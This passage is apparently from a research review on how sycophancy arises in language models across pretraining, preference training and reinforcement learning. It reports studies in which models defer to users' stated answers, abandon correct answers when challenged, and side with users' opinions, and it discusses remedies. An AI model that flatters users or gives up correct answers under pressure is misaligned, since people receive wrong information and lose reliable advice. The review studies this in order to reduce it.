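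Working vectors for the first of the four traits studied appeared within the first 0.22 percent of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens, though the starting point differed by trait. Vectors from pretraining checkpoints, including the one for sycophancy, also steered the finished model after SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, so post-training had not replaced the old internal representation of sycophancy with a new one. The same general pattern appeared in Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model.

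A working vector shows that a model can represent and express sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the model often does so unprompted. The earliest vectors also differed a lot from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 across the four traits, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining. Yao and colleagues' base models already shift towards an answer that someone has stated, and they rank sources much as the models trained from them do. Learning to predict text would tend to teach a model this habit, because an answer that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. Later training changes how strong the effect is and how strongly the model favours another answer before it sees the claim.

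### Giving up an answer when the user objects

Capitulation develops differently. Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative answer. They could measure capitulation in only three of the four base models, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

The researchers sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by how firmly the model held its answers. The three base models gave up at most about 20 percent of their answers in each group, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm groups, and almost none in the firmest group. The post-trained models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and Llama-3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Even in the firmest group, the post-trained models gave up between 6 and 52 percent. At equal firmness,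 each post-trained model gave up its answers more often than its base model did.

Deference was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT model capitulated most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in the OLMo-2 lineage the rate rose at every stage.

The sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, flipped the post-trained models' answers on 12 to 52 percent of known questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100 percent when it came in a second message, after the model had answered. Most of the models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up a loosely held answer more readily than a firm one. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, giving up nearly all of its loosest answers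 but only about a quarter of its firmest.

Base models also sometimes switched answers when the text named an alternative. Llama-3.1's base model did so about half the time, regardless of how firm its first answer was. This may be ordinary deference to a claim that comes later in the text.

The evidence on bare objections has gaps. Yao and colleagues mention a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when challenged. The two results may differ because researchers put base models into conversation in different ways. A base model might also keep its answer because it tends to repeat a letter already in the text, which would produce a low capitulation rate even if the model had no ability to withstand an objection.

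### How preference data can teach capitulation

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced a large increase in deference to one stage of the Olmo 3 recipe. They chose 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models could answer and challenged each correct answer with 11 messages that named no other answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. Six further messages did name another answer. The table shows the share of correct answers that each model gave up.

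| Model and kind of challenge | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Tülu-3-8B, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu-3-8B, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's rate under plain challenges and lowered Tülu 3's. DPO itself therefore cannot be the cause, so Blank and colleagues looked for a difference in the preference data. For about half of the Olmo 3 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every rejected one. For nearly all the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of models. The Tülu 3 developers used a similar judge for all their pairs.

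The larger Qwen model abandoned 13.6 percent of its answers under plain challenges, and the smaller one abandoned 0.6 percent. To test whether OLMo-3 had inherited this gap, Blank and colleagues generated new responses with other pairs of models and trained the SFT checkpoint on each version. The checkpoint's rate before DPO was 12.5 percent.

| Writer of preferred responses (own rate) | Writer of rejected responses (own rate) | Rate after DPO |
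|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The trained model's capitulation rate depended more on the ratio between the two writers' rates than on either rate alone. Llama-3.1-8B capitulates over three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but its preferred responses raised the trained model's rate much less, because the model it was paired with also capitulates often. Across 15 such pairs, the logarithm of the ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Reversing the two Qwen writers nearly eliminated capitulation, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56 to 39 percent, so it is not a practical remedy.

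The mathematics of DPO may explain why the ratio matters. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. DPO then works like the reward tilt, with that log ratio as the reward. In this recipe β is 5, and the two Qwen models' capitulation rates differ by a factor of about 22.5. Applied directly to capitulation, the tilt would raise the rate from 12.5 to about 21 or 22 percent, and the reversed pair would lower it to about 7 percent. In the actual runs, the rate moved in the predicted directions but further, to 38.1 and 0.6 percent.

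The tilt formula also treats each prompt separately, so it cannot explain how the habit spread to kinds of conversation that were rare in the data. Only 4 percent of the preference examples had more than one turn, a user corrected the model on a fact in just 11, and none showed the model giving in to a mistaken user. Another language model, used to rate how far each response endorsed the user's stance, found agreement in 5.9 percent of preferred responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was preferred just 10.6 percent of the time.

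Sharma and colleagues' explanation that people reward agreement therefore does not fit this dataset, though it may well hold where people make the choices. The student model seems to have learned a general difference between two writers from text that had nothing to do with capitulation. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 of the pairs that an internal measure linked most closely to the change, but the rate did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal must be spread thinly across the data.

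The comparison between preferred and rejected responses also mattered. SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the rate to 21.3 percent, while six other methods that learn from both kinds raised it to between 32 and 45 percent.

Models therefore learn to give in to a bare objection mostly during post-training. The tendency can appear at SFT, and DPO can then strengthen or weaken it, depending on which models wrote the preference data. The evidence for this comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* extends the comparison to OLMo-3 models with 32 billion parameters, including ones trained to reason.

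Because deference and capitulation have different origins, a verifiable-reward run that begins from a base model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, probably starts with deference but little capitulation. The final training stage of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 starts from a model that already has both.

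## What does the verifiable-reward stage do to deference?

Two studies from 2026 tested Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 just before and just after the verifiable-reward stage, in very different ways.

### Scores before and after the stage

Yang and colleagues ran three published benchmarks on every released checkpoint of three model families. Training for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model ends with reinforcement learning. The third family, SmolLM3, has no such stage, and its developers made the final model by merging the parameters of two checkpoints.

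The SycEval benchmark uses 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. When a model answers one correctly, another language model invents a wrong answer and argues for it in four ways: a bare assertion, a claim of expertise, an explanation, and a made-up citation. Each argument appears once as a reply to the model's answer and once before the question in a new conversation. The score is the share of these exchanges in which the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one, so it mixes capitulation with deference.

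In the opinion benchmark from Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography that indicates their position, and the model chooses between two options. The score is the share of responses that side with the user, among those that take a clear side. A model with no tendency either way would score 50 percent.

ELEPHANT tests how far a model protects the user's self-image. The score here averages four rates: validating the user's feelings on each of two question sets, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's premise without challenge.

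| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

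The last stage barely changed Tülu 3's scores. The three scores rose by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3 points, and the SycEval change is well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points on each score. DPO had lowered the same model's SycEval score by 5.8 points and raised its opinions score by 7.2. Scores can also shift without any reward, as when SmolLM3's SycEval score fell by 5.4 points after its developers merged the two checkpoints.

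Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in the reinforcement-learning stage, more than in SFT (8.0 points) and DPO (2.2 points) combined. The model sided against the user in 18.2 percent of scored responses before the stage and 6.5 percent after it. Yang and colleagues argue that models acquire most of their sycophancy in pretraining and SFT, and this result is the largest exception in their data. Olmo 3's SycEval score also rose, by 4.1 points, while its ELEPHANT score fell slightly. But Blank and colleagues found that the rate at which Olmo 3 capitulated to bare challenges stayed stable through this stage.

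### Where the Olmo 3 scores rose

The SycEval increase came entirely from mathematics, a subject Olmo 3 had just been trained on with reinforcement learning. The model gave up correct answers to mathematics problems in 53.5 percent of exchanges before this stage and 60.6 percent after it. On the medical questions, the rate fell from 82.2 to 81.6 percent.

Part of this rise may come from a change in which questions are counted, rather than from the model becoming easier to talk out of a given answer. SycEval counts only questions that the model first answers correctly, and reinforcement learning may have added new ones to that group. Suppose a model solves 400 problems and gives way in 53.5 percent of exchanges about them. If training adds 40 correct answers that the model abandons 90 percent of the time, the overall rate rises to 56.8 percent, even if the model handles the first 400 exactly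 as before. That increase would account for nearly half of the rise.

Tülu 3's overall score stayed steady, but the model accepted corrections on mathematics less often after the last stage. When it was wrong and the user argued for the right answer, SycEval found that it accepted the correction 73.5 percent of the time before that stage and 62.3 percent after it. There was no such fall on medical questions. Here, too, the group of questions may have changed, because the mistakes that remain after training are probably harder to correct. But the result also fits the evidence that this kind of training makes models more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones.

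The rise in opinion agreement differed by topic, which gives a rough way to compare possible causes. Over the whole benchmark, the odds that Olmo 3 sided with the user rose from 4.5 to 1 to 14.4 to 1. Either power sharpening with an exponent of about 1.8 or adding about 1.2 logits towards agreement on every question would produce that change. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each topic, treating the topic as a single question with two possible responses, agreeing and disagreeing.

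| Topic | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Predicted by sharpening | Predicted by an equal push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 79.8% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Philosophy | 90.3% | 95.0% | 98.2% | 96.9% |
| Politics | 75.2% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |

The topic with the least agreement gained the most, and all three ended within 3 points of each other. Sharpening should have widened the gaps between topics, because it strengthens whatever is already strong. An equal push towards agreement on every topic fits better, though it also underestimates the change on politics. This is only weak evidence, because each topic mixes hundreds of questions and the model may nearly always agree on some of them. But it suggests that something in the training favoured agreement and did not just make an existing habit more consistent.

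### Which rewards came from programs

Yang and colleagues use the label RLVR for the final stages of both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but it fits Tülu 3 much better. Programs computed all of Tülu 3's rewards in that stage, whereas another language model graded Olmo 3's general conversations, which made up about 29 percent of its prompts. The Tülu 3 models barely changed, while the Olmo 3 models became much more agreeable about opinions.

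A judge with only a slight preference for agreement could cause this if 1/β is large. Under the reward tilt, if agreeing responses score d points higher than disagreeing ones, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of exp(d/β). Olmo 3's odds grew by a factor of 3.2. With 1/β = 2, as in the earlier examples, that would require d = 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large gap. With 1/β = 10, a gap of 0.12 would be enough. This calculation assumes that the judged conversations contained opinions like those in the benchmark, or that a preference learned on other conversations carried over.

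The judge is only one possible cause of the difference. The two families also differ in their pretraining, in who wrote their preference data and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 also had less room to rise, since it already agreed with users 92.0 percent of the time before the stage. That does not explain the whole difference, because in logits, which allow for the ceiling at 100 percent, Tülu 3 moved about a fifth as far as Olmo 3.

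Yang and colleagues' method for tracing sycophancy to particular training data cannot settle this question. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the texts from each training stage activated it. In both families, the developers released the prompts and rewards of the reinforcement-learning stage but not the responses the model wrote during training. The method therefore could not be applied to that stage, where Olmo 3's agreement rose most.

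### Which questions a model gives way on

A benchmark average can stay the same while a model starts to defer on different questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measures the amount of deference separately from its pattern across questions. It covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining.

The main test uses 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". The user asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves and run every story once with each verdict, so that all checkpoints start from the same position. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without naming another, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again this evening. The model gives a second verdict, which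 the researchers read from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible words.

The neutral remark serves as a control because models often reverse a verdict without any pressure. At the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model reversed its verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark. Capitulation in this study is how much more often a model abandons its verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark.

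An item map lists the effect of the pressure on each of the 240 stories, measured in log-odds. To see whether a released model has inherited its map from an earlier checkpoint, the researchers try to predict it in two ways. One prediction uses only how the earlier checkpoint behaves without pressure. The other also uses that checkpoint's own map. They fit both on four-fifths of the stories, test them on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every story has had its turn. The partial R-squared is then

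1 − (squared error with the map) ÷ (squared error without the map)

If the prediction has a total squared error of 100 without the earlier map and 15 with it, the partial R-squared is 0.85. A value of 1 means the earlier map predicts the released one perfectly, and 0 means it adds nothing to the prediction.

The table gives the values for the maps of stated opinions in six released models. A sibling is a model built from the same base with different post-training.

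| Released model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, chat | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B, chat | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The DPO checkpoints predict nearly everything about which stories will sway the final models, while the base models predict almost nothing, so the reinforcement learning after DPO left the pattern mostly in place. The same holds for bare challenges, where the DPO values range from 0.73 to 0.95, and for complete written replies from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Of the 48 stories on which pressure changed that model's replies the most, 90 percent were also in the DPO checkpoint's top 48, compared with half in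 a sibling model's.

OLMo-2 32B is at least one exception, since most of its final map appeared during the verifiable-reward stage. The maps of the smaller OLMo-2 models had mostly formed by the end of SFT. A verifiable-reward stage can therefore change which questions a model gives way on, though it usually does not.

The measure also misses a uniform increase in deference. Suppose pressure shifts five stories by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 logits before reinforcement learning, and by one logit more each afterwards. The model now gives way far more often, but the old map still predicts the new one perfectly because the fitted prediction can include a constant. A high partial R-squared shows that the pattern across stories has survived, but it doesn't measure how much the model defers. The stable map of the Olmo 3 chat model is therefore compatible with its large rise in opinion agreement.

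### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so they are the closest available test of reinforcement learning on its own. They all start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, and each was trained on a different set of tasks.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* predicts the map of each RL-Zero model from the base model, this time pooling all 13 pressure messages. It presents the conversations in two formats, one with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and one with the model's official chat template.

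| Tasks in reinforcement learning | Predicted by the base, plain labels | Predicted by the base, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| For comparison: the six models with SFT and DPO | at most 0.09 | at most 0.14 |

With plain labels, training on mathematics or code left the base model's pattern of yielding almost intact, which is good evidence that checking only mathematics or code has little effect on it. Training on instruction following preserved only a third of the pattern. The programs that score instruction-following tasks reward doing exactly what the user asks, and a habit of obeying requests may spread to accepting the user's opinions.

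The tasks themselves probably pushed the instruction-following model and the mixture model in a similar direction. Each model's map predicts the other's at about 0.7, better than the base model's map predicts either, which would not happen if the two had drifted by chance.

With the chat template, the result is weaker for every run, and for general tasks most of it disappears. Base models have seen little text in such templates, so some of the loss may come from unreliable measurements of the base model rather than from training. But people use a released model through its template, and in that format only the mathematics and code runs clearly preserve the base model's pattern.

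These results complicate the case against the language-model judge. If the general tasks resembled the conversations in the chat recipe, a judge graded them, yet with plain labels they disturbed the map less than instruction following did. The Olmo 3 chat model was trained on both kinds of task in its last stage, so either could have caused its rise in agreement. The map also measures a pattern rather than an amount.

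### Opposite moves in the chat and reasoning models

Among the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, an opposing opinion raised the base model's chance of abandoning the planted verdict by 54 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. Post-training lowered this figure in the chat model (Olmo 3 Instruct) and raised it in the reasoning model (Olmo 3 Think), each by at most about 15 points.

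Part of the chat model's improvement may come from how the study measures deference. From DPO onwards, this model tended to reverse the planted verdict even when the user added nothing. That leaves less room for pressure to cause more reversals, so the extra abandonment shrinks.

The direction of the change also depended on the subject. The researchers repeated the test with 240 factual claims, half true and half false. An opposing opinion had an effect of 39 points in the base model, 50 in the chat model and 68 in the reasoning model. Post-training therefore made the chat model yield less on moral stories but more on facts.

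Deference itself changed less. When the user stated an opinion in the first message, before any verdict, changing that opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of answering "wrong" by 84 percentage points in the base model, 86 in the chat model and 92 in the reasoning model. The base model's increase was already close to the maximum of 100, so later stages could add little.

These comparisons are between the base and released models, so they combine the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers also left the reasoning model's reasoning section empty when reading its verdict, so its figures show how training changed its immediate response, but not what it would conclude after reasoning.

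### When the reasoning itself gives way

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five commercial or openly released models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions involved images: clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs chosen to test stereotypes. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a user push a wrong answer. The user did this either in the same message as the question, which tests deference, or after the model had answered, which tests capitulation. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the user's wrong one, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

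| Model | Push with the question | Push after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Writing out its reasoning does not by itself protect a model from pressure. Simply asserting the wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure. It changed 57.9 percent of answers on average when it came with the question, compared with 45.1 percent for an appeal to authority. In models that answer without reasoning, too, naming an answer mattered more than the credibility of whoever named it.

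The researchers also had other language models judge whether the reasoning conceded to the user, regardless of the final answer. On pathology slides, the most affected model's reasoning did so in 95.7 percent of cases when the pressure came after its answer. To test whether the reasoning caused the wrong answers, Islam and colleagues took mathematics questions that the model had answered sycophantically, replaced its reasoning with what it had written without pressure, and let it answer again. It then answered correctly in 79.2 percent of cases. This shows that the answer mostly follows the written reasoning and that the user's influence enters before the model states its conclusion. The high rate is not surprising, because the restored reasoning had already led to the correct answer.

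The pathology figures may overstate sycophancy. Each pathology question had only two possible answers, so any change from the right answer counts as giving in to the user, even if the model changed its answer at random. The study's main comparison has no neutral remark to measure how often that happens.

None of this isolates the effect of verifiable rewards, because companies build such products with some mixture of pretraining, SFT, preference training and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could produce a high rate of deference, and training aimed directly at sycophancy could produce a low one. The five models' rates range from 17 to 60 percent when the push comes with the question, so learning to reason before answering does not determine how much a model defers.

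## What happens when the checked tasks contain pressure from the user?

Deference to users may survive verifiable-reward training because ordinary math and code problems contain no user opinions. If so, adding mistaken user opinions to the problems should reduce it. Researchers have tried this since 2023, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. A reduction would show that the missing opinions matter, but not that training works by reweighting, because a method that taught models new skills would also reduce deference when trained on these problems.

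### Building the tasks

The simplest design gives the model each problem in three versions. For example, the user asks how many positive divisors 360 has and adds either nothing, "I think it's 20", or "I think it's 24". In every version, the checker returns 1 for a final answer of 24 and 0 for anything else, so a model that defers to the user's suggestion is rewarded only when the user is right.

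Training on problems where the user is mistaken should be enough to reduce deference, which the reward tilt cut from 40 to 14 percent in the earlier example. But training only on such problems could also teach a model to contradict people. Suppose every question has two possible answers and a model uses one of three strategies. It accepts the user's answer 40 percent of the time, works the problem out 50 percent of the time, and picks the answer the user did not name 10 percent of the time. Working the problem out gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. If training multiplies each strategy's share by exp(10 × its average reward) and renormalises, the resulting shares depend on how often users are right.

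| Users who are right | Model accepts the user's answer | Model works it out | Model contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| 100% | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |

An even mix works here because both shortcuts then earn 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 from working the problem out. But with four options, a claim that is right half the time is much better than a guess, so a model that solves fewer than half of the problems by itself would gain by following it. The claim is uninformative only if it is right a quarter of the time.

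*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a one-sided training set of greatest-common-divisor problems, in which the user always supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained this way also confirm wrong answers.

A very strong habit can also leave GRPO with little signal. If a model defers to a mistaken user 95 percent of the time and is right otherwise, only about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct response, and the other groups produce no update.

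### Synthetic claims and opinions

The first well-known remedy used SFT. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, but the target response depended only on whether the claim was true. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps.

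Before this training, all but the smallest model rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time, but tended to accept them if the user did. After it, the larger models rejected them almost every time regardless of the user's opinion, although the training data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model instead agreed with every false sum.

Wei and colleagues attribute that failure to missing knowledge. A model cannot learn that truth is independent of the user's opinion from claims whose truth it does not know, because the correct responses look random to it. They therefore removed each claim that a model had judged wrongly when no opinion was attached. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. Reinforcement learning similarly requires that working a problem out succeed more often than the shortcuts do.

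These results show that a model can learn to resist a user's opinion from a short round of SFT on suitable examples, without any reward. But all the sums were false, so the test did not measure whether the models still accepted correct claims.

### Rewarding correct answers under pressure

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on two kinds of prompt. In one, the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given, which tests whether the model capitulates. In the other, the question contained the user's mistake, which tests whether the model defers to the user.

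Their method, SMART, first runs a tree search over possible lines of reasoning. At the start of each step, it tries the smallest set of next tokens that together have at least 90 percent of the probability, so it explores more alternatives where the model is uncertain. It then trains the model on the resulting reasoning with two rewards. One is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other is given at each step:

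progress reward = entropy of the model's answer before the step − entropy after it

If a step takes the model from two equally likely answers to a 90–10 split, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, and the progress reward is 0.36 before rescaling. As written, the formula would also reward growing certainty in a wrong answer, so the information about correctness has to come from the first reward.

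The comparison with plain GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, is more directly relevant to the missing signal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and kind of pressure | No pressure, untrained | Pressure, untrained | Pressure, after GRPO | Pressure, after SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, challenge | 55.6 | 12.4 | 36.6 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, user's mistake | 48.9 | 6.8 | 28.0 | 48.4 |
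| Mistral-7B, challenge | 51.9 | 18.3 | 30.8 | 50.2 |
| Mistral-7B, user's mistake | 48.4 | 8.1 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, challenge | 57.8 | 13.2 | 45.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user's mistake | 56.7 | 11.5 | 37.0 | 50.3 |

GRPO recovered between 37 and 72 percent of the accuracy that pressure had removed, which is good evidence that the missing signal matters. SMART recovered most of the rest and lowered scores on tests of code, general knowledge and arithmetic by at most 2.9 points. Its scores stayed close to the untrained model's scores without pressure, so training mostly restored answers that the model could already give. Reweighting would explain this, but so would a newly learned habit of checking the user's claim.

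The GRPO gains carried over poorly to other forms and wordings of pressure. Training LLaMA2 only on challenges raised its accuracy on prompts containing the user's mistake from 6.8 to 14.2 percent, while training directly on such prompts raised it to 28.0 percent. Changing the challenge from "I don't think that is correct. Are you sure?" to a similar sentence reduced GRPO's score from 36.6 to 16.7 percent. SMART's score fell less, from 51.6 to 38.9 percent. Plain GRPO seems to have taught the model mainly to resist particular wordings.

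#### Balanced cues and matched statements

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, came closer to the balanced design. They trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions with an invented consensus, such as "90% of people choose X", that was right half the time. Besides rewarding correctness, they added a bonus for resisting a wrong consensus, a penalty for following one, and a penalty for a wrong answer when the consensus was right. If training used two options per question, as the tests did, these terms only gave some prompts more weight, because the only wrong answer to a misleading prompt is the one the consensus supports.

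On subjects that the 4-billion-parameter model had not trained on, accuracy under misleading cues rose from 70.1 to 83.3 percent. Some of this gain was probably general improvement, since on 246 validation questions the model's accuracy rose by 14.6 points without any cue but by only 5.4 points under a wrong consensus. The gap between its accuracy with a right consensus and with a wrong one widened during training from 8.0 to 9.6 points, although the smaller model's gap narrowed from 7.7 to 3.9. Training clearly improved how well the models answered questions, but it is less certain that it reduced their deference.

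Reasoning models often defer to the request when someone asks them to prove a false theorem, and write a confident proof. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) took 3,026 statements from research papers, made a subtly false version of each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to label them true or false, using a checker that rewards only the correct verdict.

Before training, the model called 38.0 percent of false statements and 38.5 percent of true statements false, so its verdicts carried no information. After training, it called 79.0 percent of false statements and 51.5 percent of true statements false. The paper concludes that the model became more sceptical, but the untrained model had often run out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Of the true statements it did judge, it had rejected about 65 percent. Training therefore made the model better at telling true statements from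 false ones, though it still rejected about half of the true ones.

The improvement barely carried over to the benchmark's own sycophancy test, where the score rose from 14.6 to 19.5 percent on 61 problems, a difference within the noise. An earlier run on fewer statements cut the model's score on the AIME contest from 69 to 40 percent, so such narrow training can seriously hurt performance.

### Opinions and personal advice

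Beigi et al., Wang et al. and Cheng et al. all tested questions with right answers. Only two of the studies described here provide evidence about questions without right answers.

Wei and colleagues found that training on their synthetic data made models repeat the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The training contained no such questions, so the effect transferred, but only modestly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning had raised agreement by 26.0 points, and the synthetic data removed 8.8 of them. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 side with the user 93.5 percent of the time, so a 10-point cut would still leave them agreeing in more than four cases out of five.

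Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used GRPO to train models on questions about mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. Each question came with evidence for one side or the other, but the user always asserted the same side, at one of three levels of authority, so the evidence sometimes supported the user and sometimes contradicted them. Because opinions have no answer key, a small classifier compared each response with the one the model had given to the same evidence without pressure. The reward had five parts, including one for staying close to that earlier response and a penalty for hedging or agreeing with the user.

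On a separate test in which the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models, from 71.5 to 55.0 percent for Llama-3.1. Asking only "Are you sure?" never made Llama-3.1 change its answer, even before training. Yao and colleagues found high capitulation rates in the same model family, so this part of the test was probably too weak to measure an improvement.

On ELEPHANT, the benchmark of personal advice, Mohsin and colleagues report improvements of 11 to 18 points on two forms of sycophancy, validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance. They found no improvement on accepting the user's framing of a problem or taking the user's side on moral questions. The penalty for hedging may explain part of the gain in directness. Training a model to resist an authority's claim apparently does not teach it to question the assumptions in a request for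 advice.

These results are little evidence of whether a correctness signal alone would affect responses on matters of opinion. Removing the reward term for factual correctness raised the measure of how far pressure shifted the responses only from 0.031 to 0.040, while removing the term for resisting pressure raised it to 0.155. Most of the effect came from rewarding resistance to pressure directly.

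### Accepting correct objections

The main SycEval scores that Yang and colleagues report count only switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so a model that ignored every objection, even a correct one, would score perfectly.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether models accept correct suggestions, using 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer while admitting to being unsure. After SFT on data that encouraged disagreement with wrong claims, the models accepted 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. They accepted 36 to 50 percent after GRPO and 65 to 80 percent after SMART. The study reports no rate for the untrained models without a special prompt, so it is unclear how much of the low acceptance came from training. Still, SMART reduced sycophancy the most and also led models to accept the most corrections, so reducing sycophancy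 does not necessarily make models reject correct suggestions.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without a user's suggestion. One uses reinforcement learning and rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often as it would have without the suggestion. No method rewards correctness. The suggestions were right in 239 of the 1,213 training questions.

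All four methods made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B follow wrong suggestions less. But on questions that the models could not answer alone, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because ignoring the user satisfies all four objectives. So including some correct suggestions in the data is not enough if the reward does not depend on the correct answer.

The improvement was usually large when the suggestion came before the answer options, as in training, and much smaller when it came after them. The reinforcement-learning method depended least on position in Llama.

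Gupta and colleagues then examined a few attention heads that had transmitted the user's suggestion before training. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Resetting these heads to the values they take when the suggestion is absent corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. Training had weakened the suggestion's effect but left the original pathway in use.

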